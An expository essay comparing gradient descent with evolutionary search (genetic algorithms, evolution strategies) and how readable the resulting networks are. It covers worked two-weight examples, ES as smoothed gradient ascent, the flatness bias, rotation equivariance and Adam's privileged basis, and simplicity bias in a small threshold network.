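# Gradient descent versus evolutionary search and how readable their solutions are

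## The two kinds of search and what it means to read their results

Gradient descent and evolutionary search are methods for finding a working solution that nobody has designed. An engineer supplies a system with adjustable numbers, most often an artificial neural network, and a way of measuring how well it does a task. The method then changes the numbers until the system does well on that measure. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each number and adjusts them all at once. Evolutionary search makes random variants, scores them, and keeps the better ones or gives them more weight. Most modern AI models come from gradient descent, but evolutionary search is still used. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune every parameter of language models with billions of parameters, which many researchers had thought were too large for the method.

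Gradient descent and evolutionary search can both produce a network that works without its makers knowing how. Researchers who examine the internals of such networks find readable structure in some and an apparent mess in others. It is harder than it sounds to tell whether the search method causes this difference, and in particular whether gradient descent produces more structured and readable internals.

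### A network with two weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each hidden unit, or internal element, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The weights are the adjustable part. Large models have billions of them, but two are enough to show how each search works.

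A small network has one input x, one hidden unit h = ReLU(w₁x) and one output y = w₂h. It should return 2 when the input is 2. Its weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, so for that input the hidden unit's activation is 2, the output is 1 and the squared error (the "loss") is 1.

For each weight, gradient descent computes how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by working backwards from the output. For w₂ the derivative is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4, and for w₁ it is 2 × (1 − 2) × 0.5 × 2 = −2. Both are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss, and w₂ has twice the effect. Gradient descent then multiplies each derivative by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 1.1 and 0.7, the output rises to 1.54, and the loss falls from 1 to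 0.21. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses derivatives averaged over a random batch of examples.

A genetic algorithm (GA) never computes a derivative. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a simple version to train game-playing networks. In each generation, the algorithm scores the whole population and keeps the top few as parents. It fills the next generation with copies of randomly chosen parents, adding Gaussian noise to every weight, and carries the best individual over unchanged. Suppose the population is the starting pair (1, 0.5) and three noisy copies of it: (1.3, 0.4), (0.8, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.3). Their losses are 1, 0.92, 0.31 and 1.80, so the two pairs with the lowest losses, (1.3, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.9), become parents. The next generation might then be (0.8, 0.9) again, plus the mutants (0.9, 1.05), (0.6, 1.0) and (1.4, 0.3), with losses of 0.01, 0.64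 and 1.35. The first mutant has nearly solved the task. The other two are worse than the best parent, which is typical, and with less lucky noise the whole generation would not have improved on that parent.

An evolution strategy (ES) keeps a single set of weights and uses the variants only to decide where to move it. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give the update as

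θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where θ is the set of weights, α the learning rate, n the number of variants, σ the size of the noise, εᵢ the random noise vector behind variant i, and Fᵢ that variant's score. Take σ = 0.1 and, to keep the arithmetic easy, the noise vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) together with their opposites. (Salimans and colleagues also evaluate noise in mirrored pairs.) The four variants of (1, 0.5) are (1.1, 0.6), (0.9, 0.4), (1.1, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.6), with losses 0.46, 1.64, 1.25 and 0.85. The score is the loss with its sign flipped. Adding up the noise vectors, each multiplied by its score, and dividing by nσ gives (1.92, 3.96). The exact downhill direction, from the derivatives above, was (2, 4). A step with α = 0.05 lands at about (1.10, 0.70), almost where gradient descent landed, and the loss is 0.22.

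The agreement is that close because two perpendicular directions cover a plane. The estimate is much rougher for a network with millions of weights. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) ran an ES with 10,000 variants per update on a network of about 3.3 million weights that recognises handwritten digits. The estimated direction had an average correlation of only 3.9% with the true gradient. After 2,000 updates the network still reached 96.99% accuracy, compared with 98.69% for SGD.

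### What each search has to go on

Gradient descent gets a separate number for every weight, which is over three million numbers per step in the digit network, while evolutionary search gets one score per candidate. OpenAI's blog post *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), which announced the work of Salimans and colleagues, describes a typical case as a million numbers going in and one coming out.

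The GA and the ES use that one number differently. The GA uses it only to rank candidates, so one that just misses the cut has no more influence on the search than one that fails completely. The ES combines all the scores, including the bad ones, into an estimated direction, which is why Such and colleagues count it among the gradient-based methods and their own GA outside them. "Evolutionary search" therefore covers two rather different methods, and a result about one may not hold for the other. The line between evolutionary search and gradient descent is even less clear when mutations are very small. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) showed that even mutating one network and accepting or rejecting each change then comes to resemble gradient descent with noise.

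Working from scores alone is slow. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, an ES could be as much as 1,000 times slower than backpropagation on digit recognition. But an ES can optimize any objective that can be scored, including those that are awkward to differentiate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an ES for this reason, since its objective depends on how a language model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about that answer.

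### Many right answers, and what the search acts on

In the two-weight network, any two positive weights whose product is 1 solve the task perfectly. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (1.25, 0.8), for example, give identical outputs for every input, so no test of behaviour could tell them apart. A method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that score equally well.

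In this example, we can work out the bias. Gradient descent in very small steps holds the quantity w₁² − w₂² at its starting value of 0.75, so it has to stop near (1.20, 0.83). The GA has no such constraint and stops wherever on the curve its mutations land. The ES improves the average score of its jittered variants. For a perfect solution, their average loss is 4σ²(w₁² + w₂²) plus a constant, as long as the jitter leaves the hidden unit switched on. This loss is smallest when the two weights are equal, so with wide noise the ES drifts along the curve towards equal weights. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that an ES follows the gradient for a whole distribution of parameter settings, whereas a conventional gradient estimate concerns a single point.

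The solution (1, 1) is no easier to read than (1.20, 0.83). In larger networks, solutions with equal scores differ in far more than the size of two numbers, and the claim is that similar tendencies there determine how readable the result is. That is plausible, but a toy example cannot establish it.

The *substrate* is whatever the search acts on: the weights of a network, a program, a layout of logic gates, or physical silicon, as with the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s. The substrate can determine whether a solution will be readable before any search begins. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026), evolution acts on symbolic rules that work alongside neural networks, and it yields policies a person can read. It also uses much more computation than the baseline, a single network that passed 98% median accuracy after 100 passes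 through the training data. The policies are readable because they consist of rules, not because evolution found them. Likewise, evolution is not to blame for a circuit that exploits the quirks of one chip if a different substrate would have had no such quirks.

### What "readable" can mean

Researchers in this area use "readable" for at least six properties, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

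*Linear readability* is the degree to which a weighted sum of a network's activations recovers some concept. Researchers test it with a linear probe, which means recording the activations on many inputs, fitting the weighted sum, and checking whether it predicts the concept on new inputs. A *specialised unit* is a stricter notion, a single hidden unit that responds to one recognisable item. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes one in a network trained by a gradient-based method to play the video game Seaquest, where a unit in the third layer fires for submarines. A network has *modularity* when its parts do separate jobs and have few connections between them, so that changing one part leaves the others working.

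A *weight sweep* tests how the output changes as one weight moves through a range. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. In the evolved network, single weights control features such as how far the mouth opens. In the network trained by SGD, the sweeps only garble the picture. Kumar and colleagues take this as one sign of a "fractured entangled representation", in which a network encodes the same regularity several times and independent features interfere with each other.

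*Compactness* means that a short description is enough to specify a solution, and it is the property most easily mistaken for understanding. Because a genetic algorithm builds its networks by adding random noise, one can store a network as a list of the random seeds that generated the noise. Using this method, Such and colleagues stored their evolved Atari networks, each with over four million weights, in thousands of bytes, compressing them 8,000 to 50,000 times. The list specifies the network completely, but a person who studied it would learn nothing about how the network plays.

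In the most demanding sense, a network is readable when it has a *recoverable algorithm*, meaning that someone can write down the procedure it follows and use it to correctly predict what the network does, including after altering the network's parts.

A network can have some of these properties and lack others, even when it is small enough to inspect completely. For example, a network can compute y = |x| with two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) with a = b = 1. One unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones, so the algorithm is easy to read. But if a is raised from 1 to 1.5, the input 2 gives 3, while −2 still gives 2. The symmetry is lost because the network never represented it and only had two weights that happened to be equal. A second network adds the two activations first and multiplies the sum by a single weight k. At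 k = 1 it matches the first network on every input, but at k = 1.5 both 2 and −2 give 3, so the output is still symmetric. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a hand-built network of this second kind and observe that most ReLU networks trained from scratch on the same function do not learn this solution.

A network can also be linearly readable without having specialised units. Let p stand for "a submarine is near" and q for "oxygen is low", and suppose a network's two hidden units hold p + q and p − q. Someone inspecting the units one at a time would find nothing they could name. Yet half the sum of the two is p, so a linear probe can recover p perfectly. Finding that some kind of network lacks specialised units is therefore weak evidence about its linear readability. Kumar and colleagues address the objection that their SGD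 network might look orderly after a suitable rotation of its activations. They think this is unlikely, and they support that view with sweeps along random directions, which do not depend on the choice of axes.

### Why most comparisons cannot settle it

A clean comparison of gradient descent and evolutionary search would vary only the search method, keeping the network, the objective, the level of success and the test of readability the same. Very little of the evidence comes from comparisons like this.

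The two networks in the skull comparison differ in their objectives and in how their architectures developed, as well as in the search method. The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Nobody set a target, and the networks grew new units and connections as they went. The SGD network had a fixed layered architecture, derived from the finished evolved network, and a fixed objective of matching the image pixel by pixel. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce the same fracturing when they pursue a single fixed objective. If they are right, the difference between the two networks is due more to having a target than to using gradients instead of mutation.

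There is direct evidence that the objective and the architecture each matter on their own. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed only the objective, adding a loss term that rewards the main network when a small second network can compress its activations. On a Picbreeder image of a butterfly, the hidden units were visibly more regular than under ordinary training. In a separate test on modular division, a transformer trained with the same kind of term generalised in less than a tenth of the steps. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds compositional internals, in which parts combine into a coherent whole, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. A comparison that uses an architecture outside that range could make gradient descent look worse than it is.

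Experiments that do hold the network fixed often measure something other than readability. *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026) trained one small architecture, with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output, on the same five tasks in two ways. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, succeeded in 100% of runs at its better learning rate, while an older kind of evolution strategy, which selects among parents and offspring, succeeded in 76.7%. This comparison isolates the effect of the search method, but it measures how often each method reached a solution, not how readable the solutions were. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) did examine internal activations. On an image-classification task, the activations found by evolutionary search were far from those SGD reached, with a cosine distance close to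 the 1.0 that unrelated directions would give. But this distance doesn't show which of the two is easier to read, and shuffling the order of a network's hidden units can produce a large distance without changing what the network computes.

Differences in skill also confound the comparison, because a network that has learned less may look messier for that reason alone. Such and colleagues tried to guard against this in their collection of Atari players by giving every training method nearly the same network and input, and by saving copies at several stages so that others could compare players of similar ability. Their pictures of first-layer weights show why this matters. In Seaquest, the weights from gradient-based training often have visible spatial structure, sometimes resembling edge detectors. In Venture, which two of the gradient-based methods often failed to learn, the weights from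 those failed runs look closer to random noise.

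## What the mathematics says about mutation, evolution strategies and gradient descent

Clean experiments are scarce, but one can work out much of the comparison mathematically. The algebra shows when an evolution strategy, or simple mutation of a network, follows nearly the same path as gradient descent, and what makes the paths differ when it doesn't. None of the theorems is about readability, so we can only infer what kind of network a search produces from the path it takes.

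### The blurred landscape that an evolution strategy climbs

Let F(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ. Gradient descent on the loss amounts to climbing F, using the slope of F at the current point. An ES climbs something slightly different, the average score of the noisy variants around the current point:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Here E means the average over the Gaussian noise ε. J is a blurred copy of F, and σ sets the width of the blur.

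To climb J, one needs its slope. Write each variant as a point z = θ + σε. J is then the sum, over all points z, of the score F(z) times the probability of drawing z, which is proportional to exp(−|z − θ|²/2σ²). Only the probability depends on θ, and its derivative with respect to θ is the probability itself times (z − θ)/σ². Since z − θ = σε, the slope is

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) ε]

Estimating the average from n sampled variants gives the update that Zhang and colleagues and others use. The derivation does not require differentiating F, so it holds even where F is discontinuous.

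The ordinary gradient reappears if we expand F in powers of σ:

F(θ + σε) = F(θ) + σ ε·∇F + (σ²/2) εᵀHε + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Multiply by ε/σ and average. The F(θ) term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, and the H term vanishes because the contributions of ε and −ε cancel. The middle term leaves exactly ∇F. Carrying the expansion one order further gives

∇J = ∇F + (σ²/2) ∇(tr H) + …

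where tr H adds up the curvature of F along every weight. As σ shrinks, the ES therefore follows the ordinary gradient. As σ grows, the extra term pushes it towards places where F curves down less sharply, which means flatter peaks. The penalty 4σ²(w₁² + w₂²) that drew the ES towards equal weights in the two-weight network is this term at work.

It is not obvious how small σ has to be, because in a large network the typical nudge to the weights is much longer than σ. Lehman and colleagues had claimed that an ES differs from finite differences, the old technique of nudging the weights and dividing the change in score by the size of the nudge. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) replied in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that when the number of dimensions d is large, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have about the same length, σ√d. Dividing by that length therefore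 only changes the scale, so for large networks the ES and random-direction finite differences estimate the same thing. In the digit network of Zhang and colleagues, with σ = 0.002 and about 3.3 million weights, the typical nudge is 3.6 units long.

Raisbeck and colleagues conclude that the shared estimate matches the true gradient only when σ is small, and they suspect that this is the regime in which the ES succeeds. Lehman and colleagues compared an ES with a large σ to finite differences with tiny nudges, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The solution depends on how far the search reaches when it tests variants.

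### Agreement on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 3.9% between the ES direction and the true gradient. But gradient descent also works from a noisy direction. When they computed the SGD gradient on two random batches of the same digits, the correlation between the two was only 39%.

Then they built a stand-in for the ES by adding random noise to the true gradient until its correlation with the original matched that of the ES's gradient estimate. Training with this noisy gradient gave almost the same learning curve as the real ES with 10,000 variants, including the small fluctuations, which evidently came from the batches of digits and not from the mutations. The stand-in takes little compute, so they could train with it for 40,000 updates. At 4% correlation it reached 98.39% accuracy, at 20% it reached 98.99%, and SGD reached 99.11%.

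A real ES needed about 274,000 variants per update to reach 20% correlation. That is 27 times as many variants for five times the correlation, which roughly fits the square-root rule for averaging out noise. At this setting, then, the ES is SGD with a lot of added noise.

However, the experiment used a very small σ, which suits a task with no randomness in the scoring. Zhang and colleagues expected noisy reinforcement-learning tasks to need a larger one. They compared accuracy but did not examine the hidden units. Two methods that take nearly the same steps from the same start should produce similar internals, but the study did not test this.

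### Mutation and rejection as noisy gradient descent

Whitelam and colleagues studied a search that looks even less like gradient descent. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to all the weights of a single network. If the loss U changes by ΔU, the algorithm accepts the mutant with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), and otherwise it restores the old weights. It therefore always accepts a mutant that lowers the loss. A larger β makes it less likely to accept one that raises the loss, and with β infinite it never does.

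To see why this drifts downhill, pair each mutation ε with its mirror image −ε, which is equally likely. For small mutations, one of the pair raises the loss by some amount u and the other lowers it by u. The algorithm always accepts the downhill one, and accepts the uphill one with probability of about 1 − βu. Averaged over the pair, the two moves nearly cancel and leave a displacement of −½βuε, with ε the uphill member. Averaging over all pairs gives

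average movement per step = −(βσ²/2) ∇U

which is gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2. Around this average there is random jitter with variance σ² in each weight. When β is infinite, the average movement is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, straight downhill however steep the slope, a version that Whitelam and colleagues identify with "clipped" gradient descent. The architecture of the network does not enter the proof.

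They tested the result on networks learning a sine wave. With 90 weights, individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. With eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. In a third test, with β = 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still matched it.

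This last point matters more for readability than the paper's framing suggests, because a researcher who inspects an evolved network is looking at a single run, not the average of a hundred. In the 7,489-weight network with infinite β, the downhill movement is 0.4σ per step, while the random movement is typically about 61σ. Most of this jitter is harmless, since most directions barely affect the loss. But gradient descent hardly moves the weights along those directions, while mutation lets them wander. I expect that to leave the weights less tidy even where the theorem holds, though how much it disturbs the *activations* would have to be measured.

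The theorem requires the loss to be a fixed function of the weights, so that the same network always gets the same score. Mutations must be small enough that the loss is nearly linear over the distance they cover, and for finite β the product βΔU must also be small. Every weight must receive independent noise of the same size, and the network must evolve alone. Unequal noise sizes still give a kind of gradient descent, but with a separate learning rate for each weight.

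With large mutations, the loss no longer changes roughly linearly over each step. The algorithm accepts or rejects a mutation based on the loss at the new point, which the slope at the starting point may not predict well. Whitelam and colleagues found that with medium-sized mutations the network still learned but no longer followed gradient descent, and that with larger ones it stopped learning.

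The theorem assumes that the network evolves alone, so it doesn't cover populations. It describes the average outcome, but some members of any population will, by luck, have a lower loss than gradient descent would have reached, and a GA copies those members over the others. In an extreme case, the GA of Such and colleagues needed only one generation on the Atari games Skiing and Venture for its median run to beat the final score of DQN, a gradient-based method. At that point the GA had done little more than pick the best of about a thousand random networks, so it had followed essentially no downhill path.

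Recombination differs even more from gradient descent, because a child that takes some weights from each of two parents can land far from both. In the two-weight network, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both solve the task perfectly, but their child (2, 2) outputs 8 where the right answer is 2, and their other child (0.5, 0.5) outputs 0.5. Such mismatches would lower the fitness of a population that recombines, so selection might come to favour weights that work with many partners, which could conceivably encourage modularity. These equations neither support nor exclude that possibility. Such and colleagues left recombination out of their GA for simplicity.

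### A narrow peak and a broad one

With a wide blur, the ES can favor a different solution from gradient descent. Suppose the score for a single weight has two peaks some distance apart. One is narrow and Gaussian-shaped, with height 1.0 and width 0.1, and the other is broad, with height 0.8 and width 1. Gradient descent climbs whichever peak it starts on, and the narrow peak has the higher score.

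Blurring a Gaussian peak of height h and width w with noise of size σ gives another Gaussian peak, with height h·w/√(w² + σ²). For σ = 0.5:

| | Original height | Width | Height after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1/√0.26 ≈ 0.20 |
| Broad peak | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8/√1.25 ≈ 0.72 |

The ES now favors the broad peak by a wide margin, because most variants of the narrow solution land outside the narrow peak. The ES favors the broad peak only when σ exceeds about 0.076, so with a smaller σ it would favor the same peak as gradient descent.

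The effect gets much stronger with more weights, because the shrinking factor applies once per dimension. At σ = 0.05 and one weight, the narrow peak still scores higher, 0.89 to 0.80. In ten dimensions, with the same widths, it scores lower, 0.33 to 0.79. So a σ that looks small may not be small for a network with a hundred thousand weights, unless most of those weights hardly matter.

The ES is still a local search, so preferring the broad peak does not guarantee finding it. Lehman and colleagues ran an ES on several two-weight landscapes. On one with many small local peaks, a wide ES passed over them and reached the best region, while finite differences got stuck. On one where the score rises along a narrowing ridge, the wide ES stopped partway, while finite differences reached the end. On a hill with its summit cut out, an ES with σ = 0.16 settled in the hole, where its central network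 scored zero but the variants around it scored well.

Population geneticists call a version of this effect "survival of the flattest". The phrase comes from a 2001 *Nature* paper by Wilke and colleagues, cited by Lehman and colleagues, on digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. By the same arithmetic as above, if mutations scatter offspring with σ = 0.5, the offspring of an organism on the narrow peak score 0.20 on average, while the offspring of one on the broad peak score 0.72. If organisms reproduce in proportion to their score, the flatter type takes over at high mutation rates, although its best individuals score lower.

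Mutation cannot push the population off a narrow peak if the best individual survives unchanged into the next generation, as it does in the GA of Such and colleagues. Lehman and colleagues observe that evolution favours robust solutions as a side effect when mutation is strong and the algorithm does not preserve its best individual. An ES favours them directly, because its objective is the average fitness over mutants.

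### The weight-noise test

Lehman and colleagues tested this on Humanoid Locomotion, a task in which a network controls a simulated humanoid robot and scores points for walking fast and efficiently. They trained the same network, with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 weights, using an ES with σ = 0.02, a GA with mutations of size 0.00224, and TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients and never perturbs the weights at random. The GA's mutations were smaller because larger ones destabilised its training. They took ten networks from each method, all with scores of about 6,000, which indicates a competent gait.

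For each network, they generated 1,000 noisy copies, scored each copy over 100 trials, and divided the median copy's score by the original's. A result of 0.5 means the typical copy walks half as well as the original. With noise of size 0.02, the ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the other two groups (p < 0.01).

More surprisingly, TRPO's networks were significantly more robust than the GA's, even when Lehman and colleagues gave the GA's networks only the smaller noise they had evolved with. Gradient descent therefore ranked between the ES and the GA, which searches purely by random mutation. The ES found robust solutions because its objective rewards them, while the GA kept its best individual and used small mutations, which put little selection pressure on robustness. So the experiment doesn't show that evolution in general finds robust solutions.

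The result has two limitations. The main test used the same noise that the ES had trained under, so it was close to a test of whether the ES had optimised its own objective. Every network also received noise of the same absolute size, so a network with larger weights could look more robust for that reason alone. Still, the comparison held architecture and performance fixed. Other researchers have run weight-noise tests on Atari agents and recurrent networks.

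Robustness differs from readability, and it isn't obvious how one affects the other. Lehman and colleagues speculate that robust networks might be more compressible, since their weights need less precision. That would make the networks more compact, but not necessarily easier to read. Sweeping a weight in a robust network would change the output less, but the smaller change could still be meaningless.

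### Which directions a search can tell apart

The remaining difference is whether a method treats every direction in weight space alike or favours the axes. Each weight is one axis, so a diagonal move changes many weights at once.

Suppose the gradient with respect to two weights is (10, 1). Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to (10, 1). Adam, which trains most large models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step this turns (10, 1) into (1, 1), which points 39 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that one runs along the gradient, the gradient becomes about (10.05, 0), and Adam steps straight along it. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even when the loss is the same.

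*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a method as *rotation equivariant* if rotating the loss landscape simply rotates the method's whole path. SGD meets this definition because the gradient rotates with the landscape and every step is a fixed multiple of a gradient. Adam does not, and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that it is equivariant only under reordering of the weights.

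Rotating the landscape rotates the runs of a plain ES but leaves their probabilities unchanged, because the probability of a Gaussian noise vector depends only on its length, so all directions are equally likely. The same holds for a GA that adds Gaussian noise of equal variance to every weight. It does not hold for a GA that mutates one weight at a time, because each of its mutations moves along a single axis.

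The loss 100(w₁ − w₂)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² has a narrow diagonal valley leading to its minimum at (1, 1). From (0, 0), raising both weights by 0.1 lowers the loss from 4 to 3.24. Raising either one alone by 0.1 increases it to 4.61, and any single-weight change above 0.04 also increases it. A search that changes one weight at a time makes progress mainly through weights that are useful on their own. This may favour networks in which single weights have clean effects that a weight sweep would reveal, though this is a guess that no theorem here establishes.

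Adam and single-weight mutation have preferred axes, while SGD, the plain ES and the Gaussian GA do not, so this property does not separate gradient descent from evolution. In both the digit experiments and the Humanoid test, the ES passed its estimated direction through Adam, so those searches had preferred axes too.

The effect of this on the solution is clearest in a case simple enough for exact theory. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies models whose weights form a product of two matrices, W = UVᵀ, as in a two-layer network without activation functions. Applying the same rotation to U and V leaves W, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Singh used nine optimisers to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3, meaning one built from only three independent patterns, from too few measurements to determine it. Many matrices fit the measurements perfectly, so the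 one found depends on the optimiser.

The four rotation-equivariant methods, including gradient descent, each got the reconstruction error below 0.3 at some learning rate. The five methods that treat weights separately never did, and Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude. Replacing Adam's separate scaling factors step by step with a single shared one reduced its error from 0.57 to 0.20. Symmetry does not fully explain these results, because one method that lacks it recovered the matrix almost perfectly with a long enough schedule, and an equivariant method that Singh designed did worse than Adam. Still, this is a clear example of two gradient-based methods reaching structurally different solutions that fit the data equally well.

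Real networks show this sensitivity too. Singh trained copies of a transformer that computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, but Adam made them diverge on the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that control attention were 56% apart. Maes and colleagues ran Adam in randomly rotated weight spaces and found that training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 language model and by 96% for an image transformer, while ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, was hardly affected. The ordinary axes of transformers evidently have some structure that Adam uses.

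### Why a feature would line up with one unit

A specialised unit is a feature that lies along an axis of activation space. If the architecture allows the activations to rotate without changing the network's function, the starting weights have no preferred direction, and the optimiser is rotation equivariant, then every rotated version of a solution is as likely as the original. A feature is then no more likely to lie along an axis than in any other direction, so specialised units are expected only if at least one of these conditions fails.

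In most hidden layers, the architecture already breaks the rotational symmetry. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations before the ReLU changes what the network computes. *Paper Review* (2025), a summary of a survey of how transformer language models work, notes that the unit-by-unit function in transformers' feed-forward layers encourages features to align with units, whatever the optimiser. Both plain SGD and a plain ES can therefore produce specialised units in those layers.

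Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Layers do this only through matrices, so one could rotate the vector and adjust the matrices to compensate. Its individual coordinates should therefore have no special meaning, but in practice a few carry values up to 20 times larger than the others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause using a language model with 200 million parameters.

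They mainly measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, each coordinate mixes many of them, so its values look Gaussian and have a kurtosis of 3. They found kurtosis far above 3. When they rotated the same activations at random, it fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values did lie along the axes.

They then examined possible causes of the heavy tails. One was layer normalisation, a rescaling step that treats the coordinates slightly unequally. They replaced it with a version that has no preferred axes, and the tails stayed as heavy. Another was the rounding of numbers in the computer. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the layers and the stream learned as well as the original. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails appeared in the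 axes the layers computed in and vanished from the stream. When every layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly disappeared, so the layers may need to share axes for the effect to build up.

That left Adam, which scales each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Elhage and colleagues reached this conclusion provisionally, by elimination, and said some unidentified mechanism could still be involved. They did not train a model without Adam.

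In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, until both had the same loss. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps. The excess kurtosis, the amount above 3, rose past 100 with Adam and stayed near zero throughout with SGD. They call this conclusive. The result is convincing for this model and fits what the symmetry argument predicts, but one small model trained on a narrow dataset cannot show that nothing else contributes at larger scale. Large values also aren't necessarily meaningful. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting interpretable directions, line up with the large coordinates, but they give no results.

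### What follows for readability

Rotation does not change what a linear probe can recover. In the submarine example, a probe recovered a feature that no single unit held. The symmetry results therefore predict that methods will differ in how many specialised units they produce, but give no reason to expect differences in what a probe can recover. A unit-by-unit comparison of Adam with a plain ES could find Adam's network more readable for reasons unrelated to its use of gradients.

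For a narrow ES, or small mutations on a single network, the theory predicts something close to noisy gradient descent, and so no large difference beyond the effects of the noise. For a wide ES it predicts flatter solutions. A small example can test how far flatness helps with structure. A version of the two-weight network with four hidden units can solve the task with one unit with weights (1, 1) and the other three switched off, or with four identical units with weights (0.5, 0.5), because 4 × 0.25 = 1. The second network encodes one regularity four times, which is part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by fracture. With σ = 0.1, the average loss of the noisy variants is 0.081 for the first network and 0.082 for the second. The wide ES therefore only very slightly favors the first, and gradient descent favors neither because its gradient is zero at both. For positive inputs, the two networks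 are rotated versions of each other.

The theory predicts very little about genetic algorithms with large populations, protected champions or recombination, which are the methods most like biological evolution.

According to a result of Whitelam and colleagues, a network that mutates for long enough at finite β visits each setting of its weights with probability proportional to e^(−βU), where U is the loss, regardless of where it started. Among functions that fit equally well, it therefore spends the most time on the one produced by the largest share of weight settings. If simple functions take up more of weight space than complicated ones, the search would favour them even without using a gradient.

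## Randomly sampled networks and where the bias toward simple functions comes from

In a network small enough to check by counting, simple functions take up more of weight space than complicated ones. Each setting of a network's weights produces one function, a rule that assigns an output to every input, and many settings can produce the same function. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting to its function. If the weights are drawn at random, the probability P(f) of getting a function f is the share of weight space that the map sends to f. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of simpler functions to have larger shares.

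### Counting every setting of a three-unit network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. Every unit multiplies its two inputs by a weight each, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1, the network has nine numbers with three possible values each, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 settings. Two binary inputs allow only 16 functions, so an even spread would give each function about 1,230 settings. The real spread is very uneven:

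| Function | Settings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 11,458 | 58.2% |
| Always 1 | 5,100 | 25.9% |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 281 | 1.4% |
| Copy x₁ | 273 | 1.4% |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 164 | 0.8% |
| XOR (exactly one input is on) | 10 | 0.05% |

Constant functions are common because they constrain few of the network's parameters. Twelve of the output unit's 27 settings make it output 0 whatever the hidden units compute. The other six parameters can then take any of their 729 combinations, so these cases alone account for 8,748 settings of the network. XOR requires both hidden units to compute particular functions and the output unit to combine them correctly, which leaves almost no freedom in choosing the parameters.

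The ranking does not follow simplicity exactly. OR is slightly more common than copying one input, and part of the lead of "always 0" comes from the convention that a total of exactly zero counts as off. But these effects are small compared with the thousandfold difference in frequency between "always 0" and XOR.

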